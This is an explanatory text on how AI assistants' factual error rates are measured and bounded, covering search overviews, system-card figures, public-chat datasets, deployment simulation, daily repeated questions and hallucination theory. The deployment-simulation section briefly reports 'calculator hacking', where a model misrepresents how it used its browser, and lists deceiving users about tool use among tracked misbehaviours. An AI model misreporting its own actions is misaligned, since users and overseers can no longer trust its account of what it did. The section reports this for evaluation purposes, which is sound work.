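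After reweighting its old sample, the library could similarly test the predicted error rate by checking 100 random answers from the new traffic. If the predicted rate of 5.6% is right, about five or six should be wrong, and twelve or more would be wrong only about 1% of the time. To test how well results carry over between subjects, the staff could predict the error rate on music from all the other subjects, then check some music answers. If such predictions were often far off, the staff would have little basis for estimating the error rate on a subject they can't check. After a model update, they could ask the old and new versions the same questions, along with some new ones in case the developer had used the old questions to fix the model.

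The encyclopedia can't settle 20% of the questions, so the staff could pick 50 of these at random and ask specialists to check the answers. If the specialists found 10 of the 50 wrong, the estimated error rate on these questions would be 20%, and the overall estimate would be 4.4% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8.4%. If they also couldn't settle another 15, any of those could be wrong too. The error rate among the 50 would then be between 20% and 50%, and the overall rate between 8.4% and 14.4%, before allowing for sampling error.

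## Measuring errors in deployed products

The library can sample its own log, but most people who rely on an assistant have no log. They depend on measurements that journalists, researchers and vendors make of products with millions of users. These measurements follow four designs, which differ in whose questions are used and which answers are graded.

| Design | Questions | Answers marked |
|---|---|---|
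| Benchmark put to a live product | A published test set | What the product shows on the day |
| Sample of real conversations | What users asked | What users received, or another model's replies to the same prompts |
| Deployment simulation | What users asked an older model | A new model's replies, before its release |
| Daily repetition | A short list that the tester chose | The product's reply to each question, day after day |

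### Benchmark questions put to Google

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models, to measure how often these summaries are wrong. Oumi used SimpleQA questions as search queries. Oumi examined 4,326 searches in two rounds, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Gemini 2 wrote the overviews in the first round, in October 2025, and Gemini 3 wrote them in the second, in February 2026.

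A program opened a browser, ran each search, expanded the overview and saved a screenshot, which a text-recognition model converted to text. If no overview appeared, the program retried several times at one-minute intervals. It also collected the passages linked from each overview. GPT-5 then judged whether each overview contained the right answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the linked passages supported each claim.

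The overviews were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully back rose from 37% to 56%. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully backed therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%. Oumi's own figure for the second round is 39%.

GPT-5 checked only whether an overview answered the question correctly, so an overview marked correct could still contain a false detail elsewhere. HallOumi++ checked whether the linked passages supported each claim, and found that they supported 67% of claims in the second round. Oumi calls the remaining claims hallucinated, although an unsupported claim may still be true.

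The study may also have missed some support, because Oumi assumed that Gemini received only the linked passages and the titles and addresses of their pages. If Gemini also received the rest of a page, or pages it didn't link to, some claims may have had support that HallOumi++ wasn't given, though a reader who follows the link would have trouble finding it too. Oumi assessed an overview only if the program could locate the passage for every link, so the percentages describe fewer than 4,326 overviews, and the excluded ones may have been better or worse.

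An answer can be wrong even when the system finds a good source. In one of the newspaper's examples, which The Decoder retells, Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. In another, it gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

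Oumi checked its judges by hand on a small sample. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Since 3% of 25 overviews is less than one, these rates presumably refer to individual claims, and claims from the same overview are not independent. The check also doesn't show how often GPT-5 marked a wrong answer as correct, which we would need to know to correct the 91%.

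### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". In Google's view, some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, and its questions are unlike the ones people type into a search engine. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected version. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other.

That reply addresses the answer key but not the choice of questions. SimpleQA Verified is drawn from SimpleQA, so similar scores on the two can't show that the questions in either resemble ordinary searches. The scores are also for Gemini models alone, whereas AI Overviews combine a model with a search engine.

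SimpleQA's makers estimate that about 2.8% of its questions or answers are faulty, which probably accounts for part of Google's 9% error rate. But GPT-5 Thinking with web search scored 95.1% on the same set. Even if faulty answer keys caused all its failures, similar faults would explain only about five of Google's nine percentage points.

The objection about ordinary searches is harder to answer, because that would take a random sample of real searches, which nobody outside Google has. SimpleQA's difficulty filter raises the error rate, but probably less for a search product than for a model answering without search, because a fact that few models get right without search can be easy to look up.

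### Wrong answers per hour

Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. If 9% of them produced a wrong answer, that would be 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. The Decoder gives a looser figure of "millions of wrong answers every hour".

Sampling error hardly matters here. Even if Oumi could assess only half of the overviews, the margin of error on the 91% figure would be little more than one percentage point. The multiplication is the doubtful step because it requires several further assumptions.

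| Assumption | How it may fail | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Every search produces an overview | Some searches produce none | Too high |
| Every search asks for a fact | People also search to reach a website or buy something | Too high |
| Real questions are as hard as SimpleQA's | SimpleQA contains only questions that some model failed | Too high |
| Real questions are as clear and stable as SimpleQA's | People ask vague questions, and about prices, rules and news that change | Too low |
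| Everything else in the overview is right | GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question | Too low |
| The answer key and the judge are right | A faulty key fails right answers, and a lenient judge passes wrong ones | Either way |
| The overviews left out were like the rest | Their links may have led to different kinds of source | Either way |
| The product has not changed since February 2026 | Google has released newer models | Probably too high |

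The first two assumptions could matter most. If one search in five produced an overview and half of those searches asked for a fact, the count would fall to about 5 million an hour. "Millions" would therefore still be correct if the original count were ten times too high, but not if it were a hundred times too high.

The count also doesn't measure how many people AI Overviews have misled, because some users check the answer and others would have found the same mistake on a website. The Decoder points out that the study didn't test whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results.

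### What ChatGPT users ask

A vendor can avoid most of these assumptions by using prompts from its own traffic. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. A language model with web access identified the factual claims in each reply and marked minor and major errors. The card appeared on the day GPT-5 was released, so the grading model apparently checked new replies to users' prompts, not replies that users had already received.

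OpenAI published these results in August 2025:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses contained a serious error. If the average of 7.2 correct claims per response was 95.5% of the total, an average response contained about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 were wrong. The share of responses with any error was therefore between 4.8% and 34%, and would have been about 29% if errors fell on claims independently. That range is relevant to users who want every detail right, while those who worry only about serious errors can use the 4.8% figure.

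All of these figures depend on the judge. OpenAI had people assess claims independently, and they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the judge tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. The claims in this check were probably not a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims. If they had been, the judge would have marked only 4.5% of them wrong, so people would have had to mark at least 20.5% wrong to disagree with it on 25%. That is hard to reconcile with the judge finding more errors. The 75% also doesn't separate errors the judge missed from correct claims it marked wrong, so we can't use it to correct the 4.5%.

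In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* again used prompts representative of real conversations. With browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five fields: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news. The news site Aigazine reports that, overall, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. For the older GPT-5 Thinking, it gives 1.1% and 7.3%, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the August chart, so the December measurements do not simply continue the August ones.

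If Aigazine's numbers are right, one model's error rate fell by three quarters on one measure and rose by half on the other within four months. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain that. The prompts, the judge or the way of counting claims probably changed, so the difference between two cards' figures doesn't measure progress.

### Testing on the hardest conversations

In 2026 OpenAI turned to prompts that it expected to cause errors. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The update, *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), used three sets: flagged conversations, conversations that depend heavily on facts, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were more than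 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial prompts and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a factuality test run only on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI recorded whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI expects the error rates in this test to be much higher than those in production. The table of contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (late October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, lists the same kind of test.

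Hard prompts produce enough errors to compare models, but an improvement on them may not carry over to ordinary use. If a new model makes 60% fewer errors on conversations that users flagged, it might make 60% fewer errors everywhere, or it might have improved mainly on the kinds of question that users complain about.

Users can flag only the errors they notice, and a plausible wrong date in an unfamiliar subject is easy to miss. Flagged conversations can also bias a comparison between an old model and a new one in favour of the new one. Suppose the two models are equally accurate but tend to make errors on different occasions. Testers collect 100 errors by the old model and give the same prompts to the new one, which gets 40 wrong. The new model seems to have cut errors by 60%, although it is no better. Running the old model again on the same prompts reduces this bias, because it will also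 get some right the second time. Its persistent errors will still be over-represented if the flagged conversations include its own.

### 800 exchanges from 2023

Researchers outside the companies can use conversations that people have agreed to make public. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built the AuthenHallu test set from 400 conversations of two exchanges each, chosen from a public collection of a million chats. Human annotators checked all 800 replies for hallucinations and found them in 251, or 31.4%.

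This is more than six times the 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, but the two figures measure different things. Ren and colleagues counted a reply as a hallucination if it conflicted with known facts, the user's request or the earlier conversation. For example, when a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what they are, the annotators marked a conflict with the request, though the description may have been accurate. Only 157 of the 800 replies (19.6%) conflicted with facts. The most comparable figure for gpt-5-thinking includes only responses with major factual errors, while the 19.6% includes factual errors of any severity.

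The AuthenHallu chats, which date from April to August 2023, also come from older models. All 25 are at least two years older than GPT-5. OpenAI's test allowed browsing, which helps with dates and other checkable details. In AuthenHallu, 60% of exchanges about dates and calendars contained hallucinations, as did 60% of those about mathematics and numbers.

Ren and colleagues kept only English chats with exactly two exchanges, and removed unsafe ones and those with very short or very long questions, which left about 48,000. They grouped the questions by topic and dropped the groups that were mostly stories or code, because annotators can't easily mark such work as true or false. This left about 25,600. From each remaining group they took the conversations nearest its centre, in numbers proportional to the group's size. The resulting sample covers the main topics well, but unusual questions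 had no chance of selection, so the confidence intervals for random samples don't apply.

Marking was difficult too. Three annotators independently marked the first 200 conversations and reached an agreement score of 0.591, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One person marked the other 200.

The paper's tests of model judges show how much the choice of marker can matter. Six open models judged the same 800 replies without searching the web. From their published scores we can work out what hallucination rate each would have reported:

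| Judge | Share of real hallucinations caught | Share of flags that were right | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.9% | 62.0% | 14% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 64.5% | 63.3% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.1% | 53.9% | 42% |

Qwen's rate almost matches the human one because its false alarms happened to offset its misses. A tester who had used Mistral instead would have reported less than half the human rate. These models are weaker judges than the one OpenAI used, and they had no sources to consult. Still, two studies of real conversations could report error rates that differ by a factor of three only because they used different judges.

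### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before a release, a developer has no real traffic for the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in use. The team picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, deletes everything after each one, and has the new model write the next reply. A model judge labels the replies for various kinds of misbehaviour, and the share with each label is the forecast. After the release, the team applies the same labels to real traffic and compares the two rates.

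The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, divided into disallowed content, such as sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. It did not track general factual accuracy, so its results can be used to assess the method but not to estimate how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong.

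Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where the gap between 1 and 10 cases per 100,000 is as large as the gap between 10 and 100. A high correlation means that the method can distinguish common from rare misbehaviour, but the forecast rates could still be inaccurate. Forecasts that were all exactly four times too high would have a correlation of 1.

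Williams and colleagues therefore also compare the forecast and real rates by dividing the larger by the smaller. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

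To find the sources of error, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have matched the rates in real traffic, but many rates differed. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test system and the live product, including how tools behaved, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the method, but all of these releases belonged to one series of chat models, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming similar results after a large change in what a model can do.

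For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did nearly as well as the simulation. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Its advantage was in predicting changes. Across the releases, it predicted the right direction for 84% of the rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

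Rates also drifted while a single model was in service, and the typical drift was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI adjusted the product's instructions during these periods. Whatever the cause, a rate measured one week may not hold for the same model a month later.

The sample also left out business accounts, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. A sample of this size is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

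Outsiders can try a version of the method with public chats. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which would misbehave less, while guessing would be right half the time.

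OpenAI has since used deployment simulation for GPT-5.6. Of the categories it covered, "fabricated facts" was the closest to a factual error rate. The simulation forecast an increase in this category, but OpenAI was not worried because the overall rate was very low and the category's judge was known to be less precise than others. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic with GPT-5.5, the median error for the group that includes this category was a factor of 1.5. This error measures how faithful the replay was and doesn't show how well the simulation predicts the next model's rates. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation since making them.

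A tester could also mark replayed answers for factual errors, as the library could by putting its old questions to an updated assistant. Wrong answers are far more common than calculator hacking, so a small sample would contain enough of them to count, but each answer takes longer to mark. The replay would cover only the next reply in each conversation. If the new answers led readers to ask different follow-up questions, those questions would not be in the old log.

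### The same questions every day

The Decoder notes that AI Overviews can give different answers to identical searches made seconds apart. A test that asks each question once therefore can't distinguish mistakes the product always makes from those it makes occasionally. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, addressed this in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* by asking leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026.

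For this first report, its staff marked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some asked for simple facts, and others concerned contested civic subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff compared the answers with their own benchmark answers on five criteria:

- factuality, meaning accurate claims that fairly represent the evidence
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
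- timeliness
- consistency over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. They also differed in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In a few cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers, and one model stopped answering coherently.

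A single test would probably have missed some of these errors. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing a right answer. A tester who asks every day for 70 days should see about seven wrong ones. The dates of the wrong answers also help identify the cause. An answer that is wrong every day after a benefit rate changes, and then becomes right, suggests outdated information, while one that alternates from day to day suggests chance in how the model writes or searches.

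Repeating the questions adds much less to what Full Fact's staff can infer about other questions. Asking 22 questions on 70 days produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but in only 22 clusters, one per question. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,540 would provide about as much information as 43 independent answers. Even if the questions had been chosen at random, a chatbot that answered all of them correctly every day could still have an error rate of up to 12.7% on the wider population of questions, by the exact version of the rule of three. Full Fact chose its questions to include subjects of public importance, where outdated rules or missing caveats can do harm, so an average over them would not estimate the error rate for everything people ask.

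Under the five criteria, an answer can also lose marks for leaving out a source or lacking balance, even if every sentence is true. Full Fact's staff had to judge such cases, and they must update their benchmark answers whenever the law or an official figure changes. Marking answers by hand every day is slow, which limits how many questions they can cover.

For the library, a short daily list of questions would work best as a way to detect changes in the assistant. The staff could ask it the same 20 questions every night and have a program report any answer whose content had changed. Several changes on one night might mean that the vendor had replaced the model or altered the search tool. In that case, the staff's 2% figure would describe an earlier version of the product, and they could draw a new random sample from the readers' questions.

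## Lower bounds on error from gaps in the training data

The methods described so far estimate an error rate by checking answers. For some kinds of fact, we can show before asking a model any questions that it must make errors. To do this, we count how often facts occur in the training text and make an assumption about how closely the model's probabilities match that text.

### Counting what appears once

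The Good-Turing estimate approximates the probability that the next item in a random sequence will be one that hasn't appeared before. It is the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the length of the sequence so far. Alan Turing devised it, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the last ten questions at a library were about Mozart (three times), bees (twice), Paris (twice), a comet, a bridge and a printer. Three subjects came up only once, so the chance that the next question is about a new subject is roughly 3 in 10. This is because only the questions about the comet, the bridge and the printer would have been on a new subject if asked last. Ten questions are too few for a good estimate, but the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of questions n grows.

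The same count works for facts in training text. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text are about people whose birthdays it states only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would give birthdays that the text doesn't contain. The estimate uses the share of statements rather than the share of people. For example, if 100 statements cover 20 people once each and ten people eight times each, two thirds of the people appear only once, but the estimate is still 20%.

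### Why a calibrated model must guess

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) turns this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. The bound covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, but not systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out without having seen them. The proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements and at most one fact per document. It also assumes that possible false statements far outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

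The model must also be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, checking calibration means comparing the text it produces with real text. If it produces each of 1,000 statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements together must make up one in 1,000 of the statements in real text, although some may never occur there.

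New text from the same sources would contain unseen facts at about the Good-Turing rate, so a calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and almost all are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n,

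where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for a large training set and a subject with far more possible falsehoods than facts. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

No proof could raise this bound much, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a model that nearly reaches it. The model usually repeats a fact from its training text, but it picks an unseen statement at random with probability equal to the share of facts seen exactly once. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than that share.

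### From judging answers to producing them

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They call a response valid if it is correct or an abstention, and an error if it is a plausible falsehood. They compare producing responses with a simpler task, the "Is-It-Valid" problem, in which a classifier labels responses as valid or not. Half of the test responses come from error-free training text, and the other half are random errors.

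Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a response if its probability of producing that response is above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of possible errors for any question. The theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the largest number of valid responses to any question. The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the share of training text that those responses make up.

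The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid response. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/E, so the model will sometimes produce it. Suppose instead that the classifier rejects 20% of the valid responses in the test. Only 80% of the training text is then above the threshold, so a calibrated model puts 80% of its probability there and 20% below. For each question, at most V valid responses lie below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so their total probability is at most V/E. The rest of the 20% goes to errors. The formula doubles the misclassification rate because valid responses and errors each make up half of the test.

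In the birthday example, suppose that 20% of questions concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. The model guesses uniformly among 365 dates on these questions and answers all the others correctly. Each guessed date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid half, or 10% of the whole test. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 10% − 2/364, or 19.5%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

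Kalai and colleagues also state the bound in terms of the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. With 20% singletons, 364 wrong dates and no calibration gap, the error rate is at least 18.0% if N is 100 million, but only 7.7% if N is one million. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model can do almost this well. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

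The classification argument also covers models that are too simple for their task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same predictions for "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of", but the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, the model will complete them incorrectly at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

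Pretraining tends to keep the calibration gap small. If a model gave too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training usually makes such simple improvements. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this explanation, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

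### Experiments with facts seen once

Outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's training text, so researchers have tested the theory on small models and controlled data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on samples of 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied how often records repeated, and counted a generated record as a hallucination if it matched no real one. As the share of records appearing only once in the sample rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose as well, so the bound allows a hallucination rate below the share of records appearing once.

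The formula also suggests that a poorly calibrated model could hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns trained language models on invented biographies and repeated some examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts. With a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, but early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. These models are tiny by current standards, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

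Other kinds of miscalibration make hallucination worse. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reuses the film experiment with models trained under differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. This training also made the models less calibrated, but they hallucinated more. Miscalibration lowers the minimum possible error rate, but the actual rate depends on which statements it makes more likely.

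### Saying more than the training text contains

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination doesn't depend on calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. They keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there is at most one true statement for every million unseen ones, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's innovation is hallucination. A model that says something new 5% of the time would hallucinate about 5% of the time, however large its training set. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid hallucination only by repeating its training text.

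Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided only whether each generated text was a review, so the experiment didn't test factual accuracy. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate.

The assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true fails when facts follow patterns. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that scientific discovery by a model would be practically impossible if this assumption held. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to name materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. They then tested it on materials added to a public database after those in the training data. At least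 one of 16 attempts named the right material in 21.3% of cases when no training example had a unique combination, and in 27.8% when every example did.

On unseen materials from the same database version as the training data, both correct and incorrect new answers became more common as that share rose. On the later materials, 98–99% of answers were new whatever the share, and some wrong answers became right as the share rose. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution shift. The singleton rate estimates only how much the training data misses from its own sources, so a count of singletons in a model's training text may not match the share of unfamiliar facts in the questions that library readers ask.

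A more abstract line of work defines a language as an infinite set of strings and studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings from it. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow the algorithm to keep making errors at a limited rate. For any rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which that is the lowest error rate an algorithm can achieve in the long run. Allowing more errors doesn't always let an algorithm produce more of the language. For one collection, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but it produces only a vanishing share of the correct strings, whether or not errors are allowed. These results are about infinite sequences, so they don't give an error rate for a chatbot.

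### Where the bounds stop

These bounds don't cover many of the errors that users encounter. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times in training text, in catalogues and reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many details. Calderon and colleagues find that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, which also points to a cause other than missing data.

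The bounds based on calibration apply to base models, which have had only pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, especially if its developers penalize wrong answers. As an extreme case, Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions these cover and says "I don't know" to everything else. The system never hallucinates but, as the theorem requires, it is a badly calibrated predictor of ordinary text.

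A system with search can look up facts that its training text mentions once or not at all, so the singleton rate no longer limits what it can answer correctly. But the model may still guess when the search finds nothing, and search doesn't help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

The bounds also don't set an upper limit on the error rate, since the 20.1% in the birthday example applies only to one specially designed model. If the library somehow learned that the singleton rate for its readers' subjects was 1%, its assistant could still get far more than 1% of their questions wrong. Its error rate could also be below 1%, because the assistant has probably had further training and may use search. The singleton rate would therefore neither support nor contradict the staff's estimate of 2%.

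### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucination if people use it as a general problem solver. They treat both the model and the truth as computable functions from questions to answers, and define a hallucination as any disagreement between the two. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* explains that the proof uses diagonalization, a method from the theory of computation.

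In outline, we number all the models and all the questions. We then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Each model is then wrong on the question that shares its number and on every later question. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world, because the real world contains the formal world and is more complicated.

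The proof constructs the correct answers so that the models fail, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about birthdays or mayors. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem and examines whether it matters in practice. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a very low error rate if people rarely ask those questions.

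Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucination is inevitable, and offer their question-and-answer database as a counterexample. Kalai and Vempala also warn against that conclusion, despite the title of their paper. The database doesn't refute Xu and colleagues' theorem, because it isn't a general problem solver and a model that abstains doesn't give the correct answer. The disagreement is largely about whether a system has to answer every question.

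In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers programs that reply to every statement in a formal theory of arithmetic with "yes", "no" or an abstention. If the theory is sufficiently powerful, no such program can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on statements that are neither. A program of this kind that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or disproof. This limit does not apply to some simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle settle every statement. Imamura notes that this does not establish whether an actual language model will do so.

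## Error guarantees for answers nobody has checked

The library can't learn how few errors its assistant makes from lower bounds based on training data, but it can control which of the assistant's statements reach readers without changing the model. The system gives every answer or claim a confidence score, uses checked answers to choose a cutoff, and withholds whatever scores below it. If new questions resemble the checked ones, this limits how often readers see an error in answers that nobody has checked. The limit holds on average over questions, and meeting it can require withholding most of what the model wrote.

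### Confidence scores

The simplest score is the confidence the model states when asked for a number from 0 to 100. Another score comes from asking the same question several times and counting how many replies contain the claim. A model that is guessing a date, for example, will often give a different one each time. This score misses errors that the model makes every time. A separate checker can also score how well a reference text supports the claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that small models built for this kind of checking did at least as well as much larger general-purpose models asked for a confidence score.

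Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. If an assistant gets 82% of its answers right and reports 82% every time, it is calibrated, but no cutoff can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For a cutoff to work, right answers must tend to score higher than wrong ones.

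Checked answers can be used to correct poor calibration. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) fitted a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into the share of answers that were right. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 61.8 percentage points to 2.9. Improving the ranking of answers by confidence is harder. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that temperature scaling, a common way to rescale confidence, leaves this ranking unchanged, so it can't make right answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

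Training a model to state its confidence may help more than rescaling its confidence scores. On five sets of factual questions, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that rescaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 35.7 points to between 16.6 and 18.5, but left more than half of the wrong answers overconfident. Training with reinforcement learning cut the gap to 3.6 points and the share of wrong answers given with too much confidence to 3.2%.

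### How well current models' scores predict correctness

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and compared their stated confidence using the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875.

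Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its score would have been worse, at 0.143, so its confidence contained information about individual answers. But the questions were unusual. One asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and another for the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

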